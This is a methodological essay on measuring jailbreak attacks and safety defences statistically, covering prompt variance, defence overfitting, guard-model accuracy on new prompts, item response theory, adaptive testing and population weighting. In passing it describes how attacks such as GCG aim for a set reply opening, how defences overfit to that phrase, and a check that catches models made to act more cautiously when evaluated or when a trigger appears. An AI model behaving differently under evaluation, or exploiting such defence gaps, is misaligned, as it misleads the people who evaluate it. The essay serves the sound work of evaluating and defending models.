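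Many repeated attempts on a small set of prompts can make a chance difference between two attacks look real. Suppose two attacks are equally strong over the whole population of requests, but the gap between their success rates varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 28 points. A team draws 50 prompts and makes 1,000 attempts on each prompt with each attack. The average gap on these 50 prompts will typically be about 4 points in one direction or the other (28 ÷ √50). If the team treats all 50,000 attempts per attack as independent, it gets a standard error of at most 0.3 points, and the 4-point gap looks like overwhelming evidence that one attack is stronger. A second team with another 50 prompts could find equally strong evidence for the other attack.

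The remedy is to average the attempts on each prompt and then apply the paired formula to the 50 differences, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. The smaller standard error is correct if a team wants to know only about these 50 prompts, but few papers limit their conclusions to the prompts they tested.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that jailbreak success varied much more between prompts than between participants. Its statistical model treated both as random factors, with a variance of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for participants on the log-odds scale. If an attempt had a 50% chance of success, switching to a prompt one standard deviation easier would raise the chance to 87%, while switching to a participant one standard deviation more successful would raise it to 66%. The prompt variance measures how prompts differ overall, not how they interact with particular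 methods, so it doesn't show how often changing the prompts would change the ranking of methods.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed jailbreak papers from three years and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to check how success rates vary with the prompts.

### Splitting the variance into its sources

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends this idea to several sources of error at once. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each source, such as raters, test questions and occasions.

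For a jailbreak study that runs every attack on every prompt and every model, the sources affect a comparison of attacks as follows.

| Source of variance | Meaning | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some requests are easier for every attack | Cancels |
| Model | Some models are weaker against every attack | Cancels |
| Prompt × model | Some requests are easier on certain models | Cancels |
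| Attack × prompt | Some attacks suit certain requests | Shrinks with more prompts |
| Attack × model | Some attacks suit certain models | Shrinks with more models |
| Attack × prompt × model | Some attacks suit certain requests on certain models | Shrinks with more of either |
| Remaining chance | Results vary between attempts | Shrinks with more prompts, models or attempts |

In symbols, the error variance of one attack's average, relative to the others, is

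σ²(attack × prompt) ÷ n_p + σ²(attack × model) ÷ n_m + σ²(attack × prompt × model) ÷ (n_p × n_m) + σ²(chance) ÷ (n_p × n_m × n_r),

for n_p prompts, n_m models and n_r attempts per combination. The gap between two attacks has twice this variance.

The interaction between attack and request type can matter far more than the choice of attack. In the example of attacks X and Y, if half the requests are how-to requests, the choice of attack accounts for 1% of the variance among the four success rates, while the type of request and the interaction account for 49.5% each. A 5-point lead on that list is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen on another list.

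Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the same algebra to ordinary tests of chatbot quality, with judge models in the place that target models have here. Across 42 systems and about 350,000 judgements, the system accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on two of the four question sets. Adding questions did nothing about the tendency of particular judges to favour particular systems. The same limit applies to attacks, since a thousand more prompts on Llama 2 can't show how an attack will rank on other models. (If the claim is only about Llama 2, the attack × model term isn't an error at all.)

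A study has to repeat each measurement to separate chance from the three-way interaction. When Anand first tried this, the service returned a stored copy of the original response in 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges looked perfectly consistent.

Public data for this kind of analysis already exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page describes success-or-failure results for six models, 113 attack programs and 50 AdvBench prompts, up to 33,900 outcomes. These are enough to estimate how strongly attacks interact with prompts within AdvBench. The page doesn't show this interaction because its grid plots models against 48 prompts without separating the attacks. The results also come from a single judge, whose errors on particular attacks could look like interactions.

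### Defences tested on familiar prompts

Comparisons of defences have the same problem, and a defence can also look effective or harmful depending on which attacks it is tested against. Hong and colleagues tested RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. It lowered the success rates of two attacks, GPTFuzzer and IFSJ, by 36 points each, but raised those of four others by 15 to 26 points. Averaged over 20 attacks, it made the models slightly less safe according to the main judge and slightly safer according to two others.

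Defences are also trained on examples, which may resemble the test prompts. Suppose defence D blocks 95% of attacks on prompts like those it was trained on and 60% of attacks on others, while defence E blocks 80% of both. On a list where 70% of the prompts resemble D's training data, D scores 84.5% and E scores 80%. On entirely unfamiliar prompts, D scores 60% and E scores 80%. Switching to another public set may not help much, because the later sets draw on AdvBench.

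A defence can overfit to an attack's target phrase as well as to the test prompts. GCG and many other attacks search for text that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues measured the probability that several models assigned to such an opening after a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. Several models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, likely because similar openings appeared in that training as examples of what to avoid. Such a model could resist GCG because it has learned to avoid the phrase, yet still give harmful answers that begin differently.

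This experiment is indirect evidence, since it used one harmless prompt and did not measure attack success. Beyer and colleagues also cite the HarmBench paper's R2D2 defence, which was trained against GCG. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the set phrase, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on that phrase much less.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of familiarity more directly. Fomin used 18 public datasets to train classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama 3.1, the AUC was 0.996 when the training data included other prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in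 turn and tested on it. Across four models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Only the training data changed in the second test, so the prompts were no harder. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise datasets as well as attacks. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source was enough to classify it correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. This doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

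The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ, so it could somewhat exaggerate the fall. The accuracy figures for individual datasets avoid this problem. They show gaps of 1 to 25 points between an official test split and a left-out dataset.

### Spectrum bias

A defence can also do worse on new prompts because they are harder to recognise. Doctors call this spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if researchers try it on patients with obvious disease and on healthy volunteers. In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues compared published studies of many diagnostic tests. Studies that used separate groups of known patients and healthy people overstated accuracy, measured as an odds ratio, about threefold relative to studies of the patients a clinic would see.

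A guard model tests for harmful requests, and overt requests are the obvious cases. Suppose guard G catches 95% of overt requests and 50% of disguised ones, while guard H catches 80% of both.

| Share of overt requests | Guard G | Guard H |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.635 | 0.80 |

A guard's detection rate depends on the mix of harmful prompts in the test, although people often treat it as a fixed property because it doesn't depend on the number of harmless ones. The false alarm rate similarly depends on the harmless prompts. It will be low if they are everyday questions and higher if they sound alarming, as the harmless prompts in XSTest do.

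### Guard models on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. Most of the new prompts put a harmful aim in a professional setting, such as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, and its lead over every other guard was highly significant by McNemar's test. On the new prompts alone, however, four other guards did better. Although all ten guards faced the same prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B's significant lead held only for a mix in which nine in ten prompts were public.

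Young reports that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and that every guard lost accuracy. But about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with about 7% of the new ones, and a guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless ones right. The last two columns show estimated detection rates for harmful prompts alone, assuming each guard is equally accurate on harmless prompts in both groups.

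| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

(Young's prompt counts by source don't add up to the stated total, but this split reproduces the published overall accuracies.)

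The smaller share of harmless prompts accounts for all but about 3 points of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall in accuracy. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, detection itself fell, by about 61 and 46 points.

Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but says the data can't prove it. Spectrum bias could explain the same drops in performance, because the new prompts are better disguised and Young wrote them expecting the disguise to work. Some of the new prompts may also be invalid. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that allows it is arguably right.

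Testing guards on fresh prompts written in the same overt style as the public ones could distinguish between these explanations. A guard that had merely memorised the public prompts would miss many of the fresh ones, while one that recognises overt wording would still catch them and fail only on the disguised requests.

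## Estimating the difficulty of each prompt with item response theory

Young's detection rates don't measure how difficult the new prompts are in general, because each rate depends on both the prompts and the guard. Exam boards have the same problem when students take different exams. Their main tool for it is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. In a safety test, the language model is the student, each prompt is a question (or item), and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

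### The two-parameter model

Both of the main IRT studies of safety benchmarks use the two-parameter logistic model (2PL):

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's safety ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ converts any number to a probability and maps zero to 50%, so a model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely to it.

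Difficulty is defined from the model's side. A difficult prompt is one on which even fairly safe models comply, which makes it an easy target for an attacker. (The section on repeated attempts used "hard" the other way round, for prompts that are hard to break.)

The table shows how often two models fail on prompts of three difficulties, all with a = 1.

| Difficulty b | Failure rate, θ = 1 | Failure rate, θ = 2 |
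|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |

The first model's failure rate could be 12%, 50% or 88%, depending on which prompts are used to test it. If one team tested it on the easiest prompts and another team tested the second model on the most difficult ones, the results would be 12% and 73%, and the second model would look far worse even though it is safer. A raw failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prompts were.

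Discrimination (a) controls how sharply a prompt separates models. Take a prompt with b = 1 and two models with abilities of 0 and 2. If a = 0.5, they fail 62% and 38% of the time. If a = 2, they fail 88% and 12% of the time, so a single response is much stronger evidence of which model produced it.

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. Raising θ slightly changes P at a rate of aP(1 − P), and a single response has a variance of P(1 − P). The information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

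I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information). To measure a model with θ = 1 with a standard error of 0.3, a test needs total information of 1 ÷ 0.3², or about 11.1.

| Prompt | Information at θ = 1 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.25 | 45 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 0.105 | 106 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 1.00 | 12 |
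| a = 2, b = −1 | 0.071 | 158 |

High discrimination helps only if the prompt's difficulty suits the model being tested. In the last row, the model responds safely 98% of the time, so one more safe response adds almost no information. Overtly worded requests that nearly every model refuses have this problem.

### Calibration and adaptive testing

Nobody knows a, b or θ in advance. Researchers estimate them by calibration, which works like this:

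1. Send every prompt to a group of models and record each response as 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe).
2. Remove prompts on which all the models did the same, since these show no differences between them.
3. Fix the scale. Adding 1 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the usual choice is to assume that abilities in the group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
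4. Find the values of a and b that make the recorded responses most probable.

With a and b fixed, a new model needs to answer only some of the prompts. It can be compared with a model that answered different prompts, as long as all the prompts were calibrated together.

Computerised adaptive testing chooses those prompts one at a time. It starts with an ability estimate of 0 and sends the prompt that is most informative at that value. After each response it updates the estimate and picks the next prompt. The test stops after a set number of prompts or once the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

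Suppose the first prompt has a = 2 and b = 0, and the model responds safely. This response, combined with the assumption about the group's abilities, moves the estimate from 0 to 0.52 and cuts the standard error from 1 to 0.75. The next prompt has a = 2 and b = 0.5, close to the new estimate. The model fails, which lowers the estimate to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59.

An adaptive test selects each new prompt so that the model has a good chance of either passing or failing. A safe model and an unsafe one may therefore both fail on about half the prompts they get, so the raw failure rate is not an ASR. Testers have to report the ability estimate or convert it into a predicted score on the full list.

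### Eight benchmarks and at least two abilities

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calibrated eight benchmarks with up to 192 chat models. After cleaning, 5,067 of the 5,255 items remained. The paper estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why the eight abilities correlate.

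One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows how the benchmarks fell into three groups.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
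| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | BLEURT-20, a trained similarity score | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful | String matching | Contextual harm |

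Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the other. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

AdvBench's placement is surprising because its short, overt requests resemble HarmBench's standard ones, yet it landed in a different group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call that group "contextual harm", which poorly describes single sentences with almost no context. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC do share another feature, as they are the only benchmarks in the study that use string matching.

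Scoring both benchmarks with the same string search could create a factor by itself. A model that often refuses in words the search doesn't recognise will lose points on both, however safe it is. The two sets of scores will then correlate because of how models phrase refusals. The comparison of judges by Nguyen and colleagues showed that a string search can have a very large effect on scores.

All three groups line up with the type of judge. Language models score the first group, smaller trained scorers the second and string matching the third. Scoring is unlikely to explain everything, since the content of the prompts would itself lead us to expect a trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. But it is a serious rival explanation for AdvBench's separate factor, as AdvBench's correlation with Health-ORSC is only moderate (0.58). The researchers could test this by having HarmBench's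 judge rescore the saved AdvBench responses. If AdvBench then moved into the refusal group, the separate factor would have come from the scoring.

The third factor is also the least certain of the three. Some of the statistical criteria favour two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe "at least two" abilities as the robust conclusion. That is enough to cast doubt on a single overall safety score. Averaging all eight benchmarks mixes some that reward refusal with one that penalises it. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, the ranking from 25 random items correlated at 0.82 with the full ranking, up from 0.65. This helped more than replacing random selection with any of the selection methods they tested. (Reversing it makes the average a better measure of strictness, though, and a model that refuses everything would score very well.)

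### Telling the safest models apart

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same item response model to six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models on each. Rankings by estimated ability almost perfectly matched rankings by plain safety score (the share of items handled safely), with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00.

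That agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence. In the 2PL, a model's responses affect its ability estimate only through a count of safe responses weighted by each item's discrimination. Over hundreds of items, weighted and unweighted counts will nearly always rank models similarly.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models near the top of the scale. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ in estimated ability by nearly five units.

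Most of that separation comes from the shape of the scale. The benchmark has 1,000 items, so those two scores mean 43 failures and one failure, which is already a clear difference. Converting the scores to log-odds, without IRT, puts them 3.8 units apart. The highest estimates are also the least certain, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. IRT can add to the raw counts by distinguishing between two models with the same number of failures, if one of them failed on prompts that usually only unsafe models fail.

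More practically, an adaptive test needs few items. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated the items on most of the models, then compared short tests with the full benchmark on ten held-out models. The table shows how many adaptive items it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well a random subset of the same size did.

| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation from random items |
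|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

On the first four benchmarks, adaptive testing saved between 80% and 99.9% of the items and clearly beat random selection. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well as adaptive testing. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test still hadn't reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556.

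These savings don't include the work of calibration, which for AIR-Bench required about 410,000 responses from 72 models. Public leaderboard records already contained those responses, so calibration took little extra work, but a team starting from nothing would need to test many models before the savings made up for it. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend IRT for benchmarks that people will run repeatedly.

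A correlation of 0.90 is also a modest target. If all ten held-out models swapped places with a neighbour, the rank correlation would still be 0.94. A six-item test can separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but it can't reliably rank two similar models.

### Prompts that look informative by luck

Choosing the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination is risky because the estimates come from a limited number of models. Some prompts will look more discriminating than they are, and those are more likely to be selected. Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance, and van der Linden and Glas point out in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that it affects any method that selects the best subset of variables.

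Suppose all 520 AdvBench prompts had a true discrimination of exactly 1, and the estimates had a typical error of 0.3. The 25 highest estimates would average about 1.62. In a new group of models, the same 25 prompts would average about 1, only 62% of the original estimate. The same regression to the mean affects prompts selected because a model once failed on them.

IRT also works less well when there are few test-takers. If every model above a certain ability responds safely to a prompt and every model below it fails, the best-fitting value of a is infinite. Such a split rarely happens by chance in human exams, which usually have thousands of test-takers, but the safety studies have more prompts than models on nearly every benchmark.

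Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two random halves and calibrating the prompts separately on each. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their discrimination in the second. They then repeated this with regularisation, which pulls extreme values towards the middle by adding a mild assumption that such values are unlikely.

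| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, no regularisation | Discrimination kept, with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Information depends on the square of a, so precision falls by a larger proportion than discrimination does. For prompts matched to the model's ability, keeping 28% of the discrimination means keeping about 8% of the information, so the true standard error would be about 3.6 times the reported one. With regularisation, it would still be about 1.5 times the reported one. These figures are rough because the estimates from the second half also contain errors, but the error bars for a short test clearly shouldn't come from the data used to select its items.

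Van der Linden and Glas propose cross-validation as a remedy. Evaluators can use one group of models to pick the prompts and a separate group to estimate the prompts' properties.

Cross-validation won't catch errors caused by duplicate prompts, because the same errors will recur in any new group of models. The 2PL assumes that responses to different prompts are independent once ability is taken into account. Near-copies break this assumption, because a model that refuses one will usually refuse the others. Responses to one copy then predict responses to the others well, which can make the copies look highly discriminating. For a set as repetitive as AdvBench, a list of the 25 "most informative" prompts could contain several versions of one request, so evaluators should group duplicates before calibration.

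### Random subsets are hard to beat

Even with regularisation, careful selection helped mainly on very short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptive items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items the advantage was 4% to 21%. At 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for the average of all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

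This seems to conflict with the HarmBench result from Spagliardi and colleagues, in which random items did just as well from the start. However, one study measured errors in the predicted score while the other measured rankings, and they used different models and different parts of HarmBench (296 items and 400 items). Any advantage on HarmBench is probably small and limited to tests of a few dozen items.

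Research on tests of knowledge and reasoning suggests the same conclusion. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from 50 items, across 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, fitting a regression to convert the score on a random subset into a full score cut the average error by 37% compared with using the subset's plain average. An IRT method that also chose its items carefully cut it by 30%. Modelling the link between the subset and the full benchmark evidently mattered more than choosing the items.

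They then calibrated the methods on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, as happens when a developer releases a better model. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the average of a random subset. One new method did, though only modestly, by using the sampled responses to correct its predictions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) got a similar result after calibrating on the bottom half or bottom 70% of models and testing on the top 30%. Random averages did better than every method except that same correction.

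In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, no method of selecting items reached that rate for models less than 3.5 points apart. With 25 items, about half the pairs in a group of 32 similar-sized models were too close to rank reliably. With about 250 items, the methods could separate models about 2 points apart, and random selection did as well as the others. Many published comparisons of safe models depend on differences of only a few points.

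Random selection does have a weakness, which is an occasional very bad draw. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, show why this happens. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so if a subset happens to be too easy, it raises nearly every model's score together. Testing more models doesn't average this out. (The shared error should mostly cancel when people compare models on the same subset, so it does more harm to the reported rates than to the ranking.)

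BestRand runs five cheap "probe" models on a pool of items, draws 128 random subsets of the pool, and keeps the subset on which the probes' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. On 44 text benchmarks, this reduced the average error from 3.47 points to 2.92. When the tested models differed from the earlier ones in ability, family or release date, its average error was 1.69 points, compared with 1.95 for a random subset and 2.36 for a method based on IRT. Every method that learned from past results did worse than random selection in those tests.

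The rule for choosing among the 128 draws is fixed in advance and never uses the results of the models under test, so it avoids the cherry-picking described in the section on small subsets. The comparison must exclude the probes, because the subset is matched to their scores.

None of these four studies tested jailbreaks. Safety lists contain many prompts that nearly all models refuse, so a random subset of one may include more uninformative items than a random subset of a mathematics test. That could explain the large gains from adaptive testing on AIR-Bench and Anthropic Red Team. Calibrated items are probably worth using for a quick check with ten or twenty prompts. Most jailbreak papers use 50 prompts or more. At that size, a random sample works almost as well as calibrated items and is more reliable for new kinds of models.

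A subset of prompts tuned to string matching may also be a poor choice for a study that uses a language model as its judge. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloCosm*, chose items to represent a benchmark on one metric and then used them for other metrics from the same benchmark. The chosen items did worse than random ones in 70.5% to 97.7% of comparisons, depending on the selection method. Jailbreak judges differ from one another at least as much as some of those metrics do.

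### Difficulty can change under attack

The biggest gap for jailbreak research is that neither safety study applied different attacks to the same base prompts. Both used the benchmark prompts as published, some of which already contain adversarial wording. The studies' difficulty estimates therefore may not hold once an attack has rewritten the prompts.

Some evidence suggests that attacks change how much prompts differ in difficulty. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues report rates of unsafe responses by type of hazard for the same prompts with and without an attack. Without an attack, the rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, they ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%. On the log-odds scale that IRT uses, the gap between the highest and lowest hazard shrank from 2.8 units to 0.5.

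These are category averages, so individual prompts may still differ greatly under attack. But a prompt that models refuse very easily in its plain form can evidently become almost as difficult to refuse as the others. Prompts chosen for their difficulty without an attack might therefore have the wrong difficulties for an experiment that uses one.

A simple extension of the 2PL would add a strength δ for each attack:

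P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b − δ)).

This assumes that an attack makes every prompt more difficult by the same amount. The earlier examples of attacks swapping ranks show that this is often false, and the shrinking gap between hazards suggests the same. Calibrating the attacked prompts directly would be safer. The h4rm3l data described earlier have results for 50 prompts from up to 678 combinations of model and attack. Each combination could serve as one test-taker, which would give far more test-takers per prompt than either safety study had. The ability estimate would then describe a model facing a particular attack, and the combinations would not be independent, since they involve only six models.

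Removing prompts on which every model gets the same result also changes the measured success rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 items in cleaning, mostly or entirely because all the models did the same on them. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less, which with 77 models also means only the unanimous ones. Such items can't help rank models, but they count towards a success rate. If every model refuses 100 of 400 prompts and an average model fails on 10% of the rest, its failure rate is 7.5% on the full list and 10% on the cleaned one. Cleaning also removes any prompt on which every model fails, which may be the most important finding in the test.

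Whether models respond unanimously to a prompt also depends on which models are tested. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that all item parameters are specific to the group of models, not fixed properties of the prompts. A prompt that every current model refuses could still distinguish between models in the next generation, or between the same models under attack.

A short test can't be more representative than the list it was built to reproduce. If ten items predict a HarmBench score perfectly, the predicted score also reflects HarmBench's large share of copyright requests and any faults in its judge. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, add that when items aren't selected at random, the selected items alone can't show whether a correction for the selection has worked.

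### Checking for prompts that are unfair to one family

The 2PL assumes that a safer model is more likely to respond safely to every prompt on the list. But a prompt may be unusually difficult for one developer's models. Exam designers look for questions with a similar problem by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it.

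Matching on ability is essential. If models from family F fail on a prompt 60% of the time and models from family G fail 30% of the time, the prompt isn't necessarily unfair, because family F may be less safe in general. The test compares models with the same θ by adding a term to the 2PL:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b) + γg),

where g is 1 for models in family F and 0 for those in family G. If γ is zero, family makes no difference once ability is known. If γ is −2, a model from family F that would otherwise have an even chance of responding safely will fail 88% of the time.

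There are too few models to test prompts one at a time for differences between developers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had six models from Anthropic and 17 from OpenAI. On a prompt with a 50% failure rate, the gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 24 points, so it would have to reach roughly 47 points to be significant. Testing all 5,067 prompts at the 5% level would also produce about 250 false positives.

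It is more realistic to test groups of prompts, such as all those that one model wrote or that passed one filter. JMedEthicBench came close to this when it compared conversations written by a model's own family with those written by other model families.

A DIF test can also miss a bias that affects the whole list. If every prompt puts family F at the same disadvantage, the family's estimated abilities fall and no single prompt stands out. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in translated benchmarks, where groups can't be properly matched on ability because language affects overall performance. A list built from one family's failures has the same problem, so models should be matched on ability using prompts from other sources.

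Another approach needs no predefined groups. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a simpler IRT model, in which all items have equal discrimination, and gives every model and item a position on a shared map. The distance between a model and an item reflects how well or badly the model does on that item relative to its general ability. Related models that are close together on the map probably share weaknesses.

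IRT can also flag a model whose responses don't fit the scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated how improbable each model's pattern of responses was, given its estimated ability. They told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The check caught 90% of runs when the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% when it applied only if a trigger phrase appeared, with a false alarm rate of 10%. It caught only 35% when the caution applied to every prompt, because the model then looked much like an ordinary safer one. The check might also detect a defence trained on part of a public list, because the model would be unexpectedly safe on certain prompts, though the study didn't test this.

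A prompt may be flagged because it is unfair, for instance if the judge mistakes one model family's habits of phrasing for compliance. Or one developer's models may really be worse at refusing requests for malware, in which case the prompt reveals a real weakness and should stay in the test. The statistics are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the prompt and the responses to tell them apart.

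## Correcting for selection with sampling designs and weights

A short test built with item response theory inherits any bias in the prompt list it was drawn from. To correct for biased selection, survey statisticians and epidemiologists mainly either draw the sample at random with known probabilities or weight the results afterwards. Both methods require choosing a target population first. This is the hardest step because it depends on what people want to know, which no calculation can determine.

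### Which requests should count

Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of requests for fake product reviews, 30% of requests for malware and 5% of requests for help with chemical weapons. The table gives the overall success rate for four target populations, using invented shares and harm figures.

| Target population | Weights (reviews, malware, chemical weapons) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Categories in a written policy, counted equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 35% |
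| Logged misuse | 90%, 9%, 1% | 66% |
| Logged misuse × harm per success (1, 10 and 1,000) | 7.6%, 7.6%, 84.7% | 12% |
| Worst case, taken as the easiest kind of request | 100%, 0%, 0% | 70% |

With a written policy, anyone can check whether a request is forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest treating a jailbreak as successful if an expert judges that the response violates the policy, so that the requests and the success criteria are based on the same document. But a policy doesn't show how often people make each kind of forbidden request.

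Logs of real use can supply the missing frequencies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew a uniform random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the undesirable replies. They tested whether this predicted which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", the harder set built from earlier models' failures. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the random sample were right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

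This is direct evidence that prompts chosen for past failures are a poor guide to ordinary use, though it rests on few categories. For GPT-5.4, the random sample gave the closer estimate in six of nine categories of forbidden content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study, the random sample was no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

Logs also miss some conversations. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. People planning a crime have good reason to use a temporary chat or to opt out. Other logs contain only conversations that someone noticed. Kawano and colleagues point out that a complaint or an automatic flag often determines which conversations a human grader sees, so a collection of "known misuse" may already have passed through a moderation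 filter.

Severity weights account for some successful jailbreaks doing far more harm than others. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a paper on defences for language models, suggests weighting attacks by their severity and by how likely attackers are to use them. When Maple and colleagues decided which MLCommons results were safe to publish, they considered much of what a severity scale would need for each hazard: how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had a lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. They used these factors only for disclosure, and every hazard has the same number of prompts. Harm figures are also rough guesses, and changing the one for chemical weapons from 1,000 to 100 would raise the severity-weighted rate in the table from 12% to 34%.

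People often confuse the worst case with the request most likely to succeed. In the last row of the table, that request is the fake review, which is the least harmful of the three. Anyone looking for the worst case should first restrict the population to serious requests and then find the highest success rate among them.

### When attackers choose their requests

Attackers don't pick requests at random. They look for whatever works, which seems to make any average the wrong quantity.

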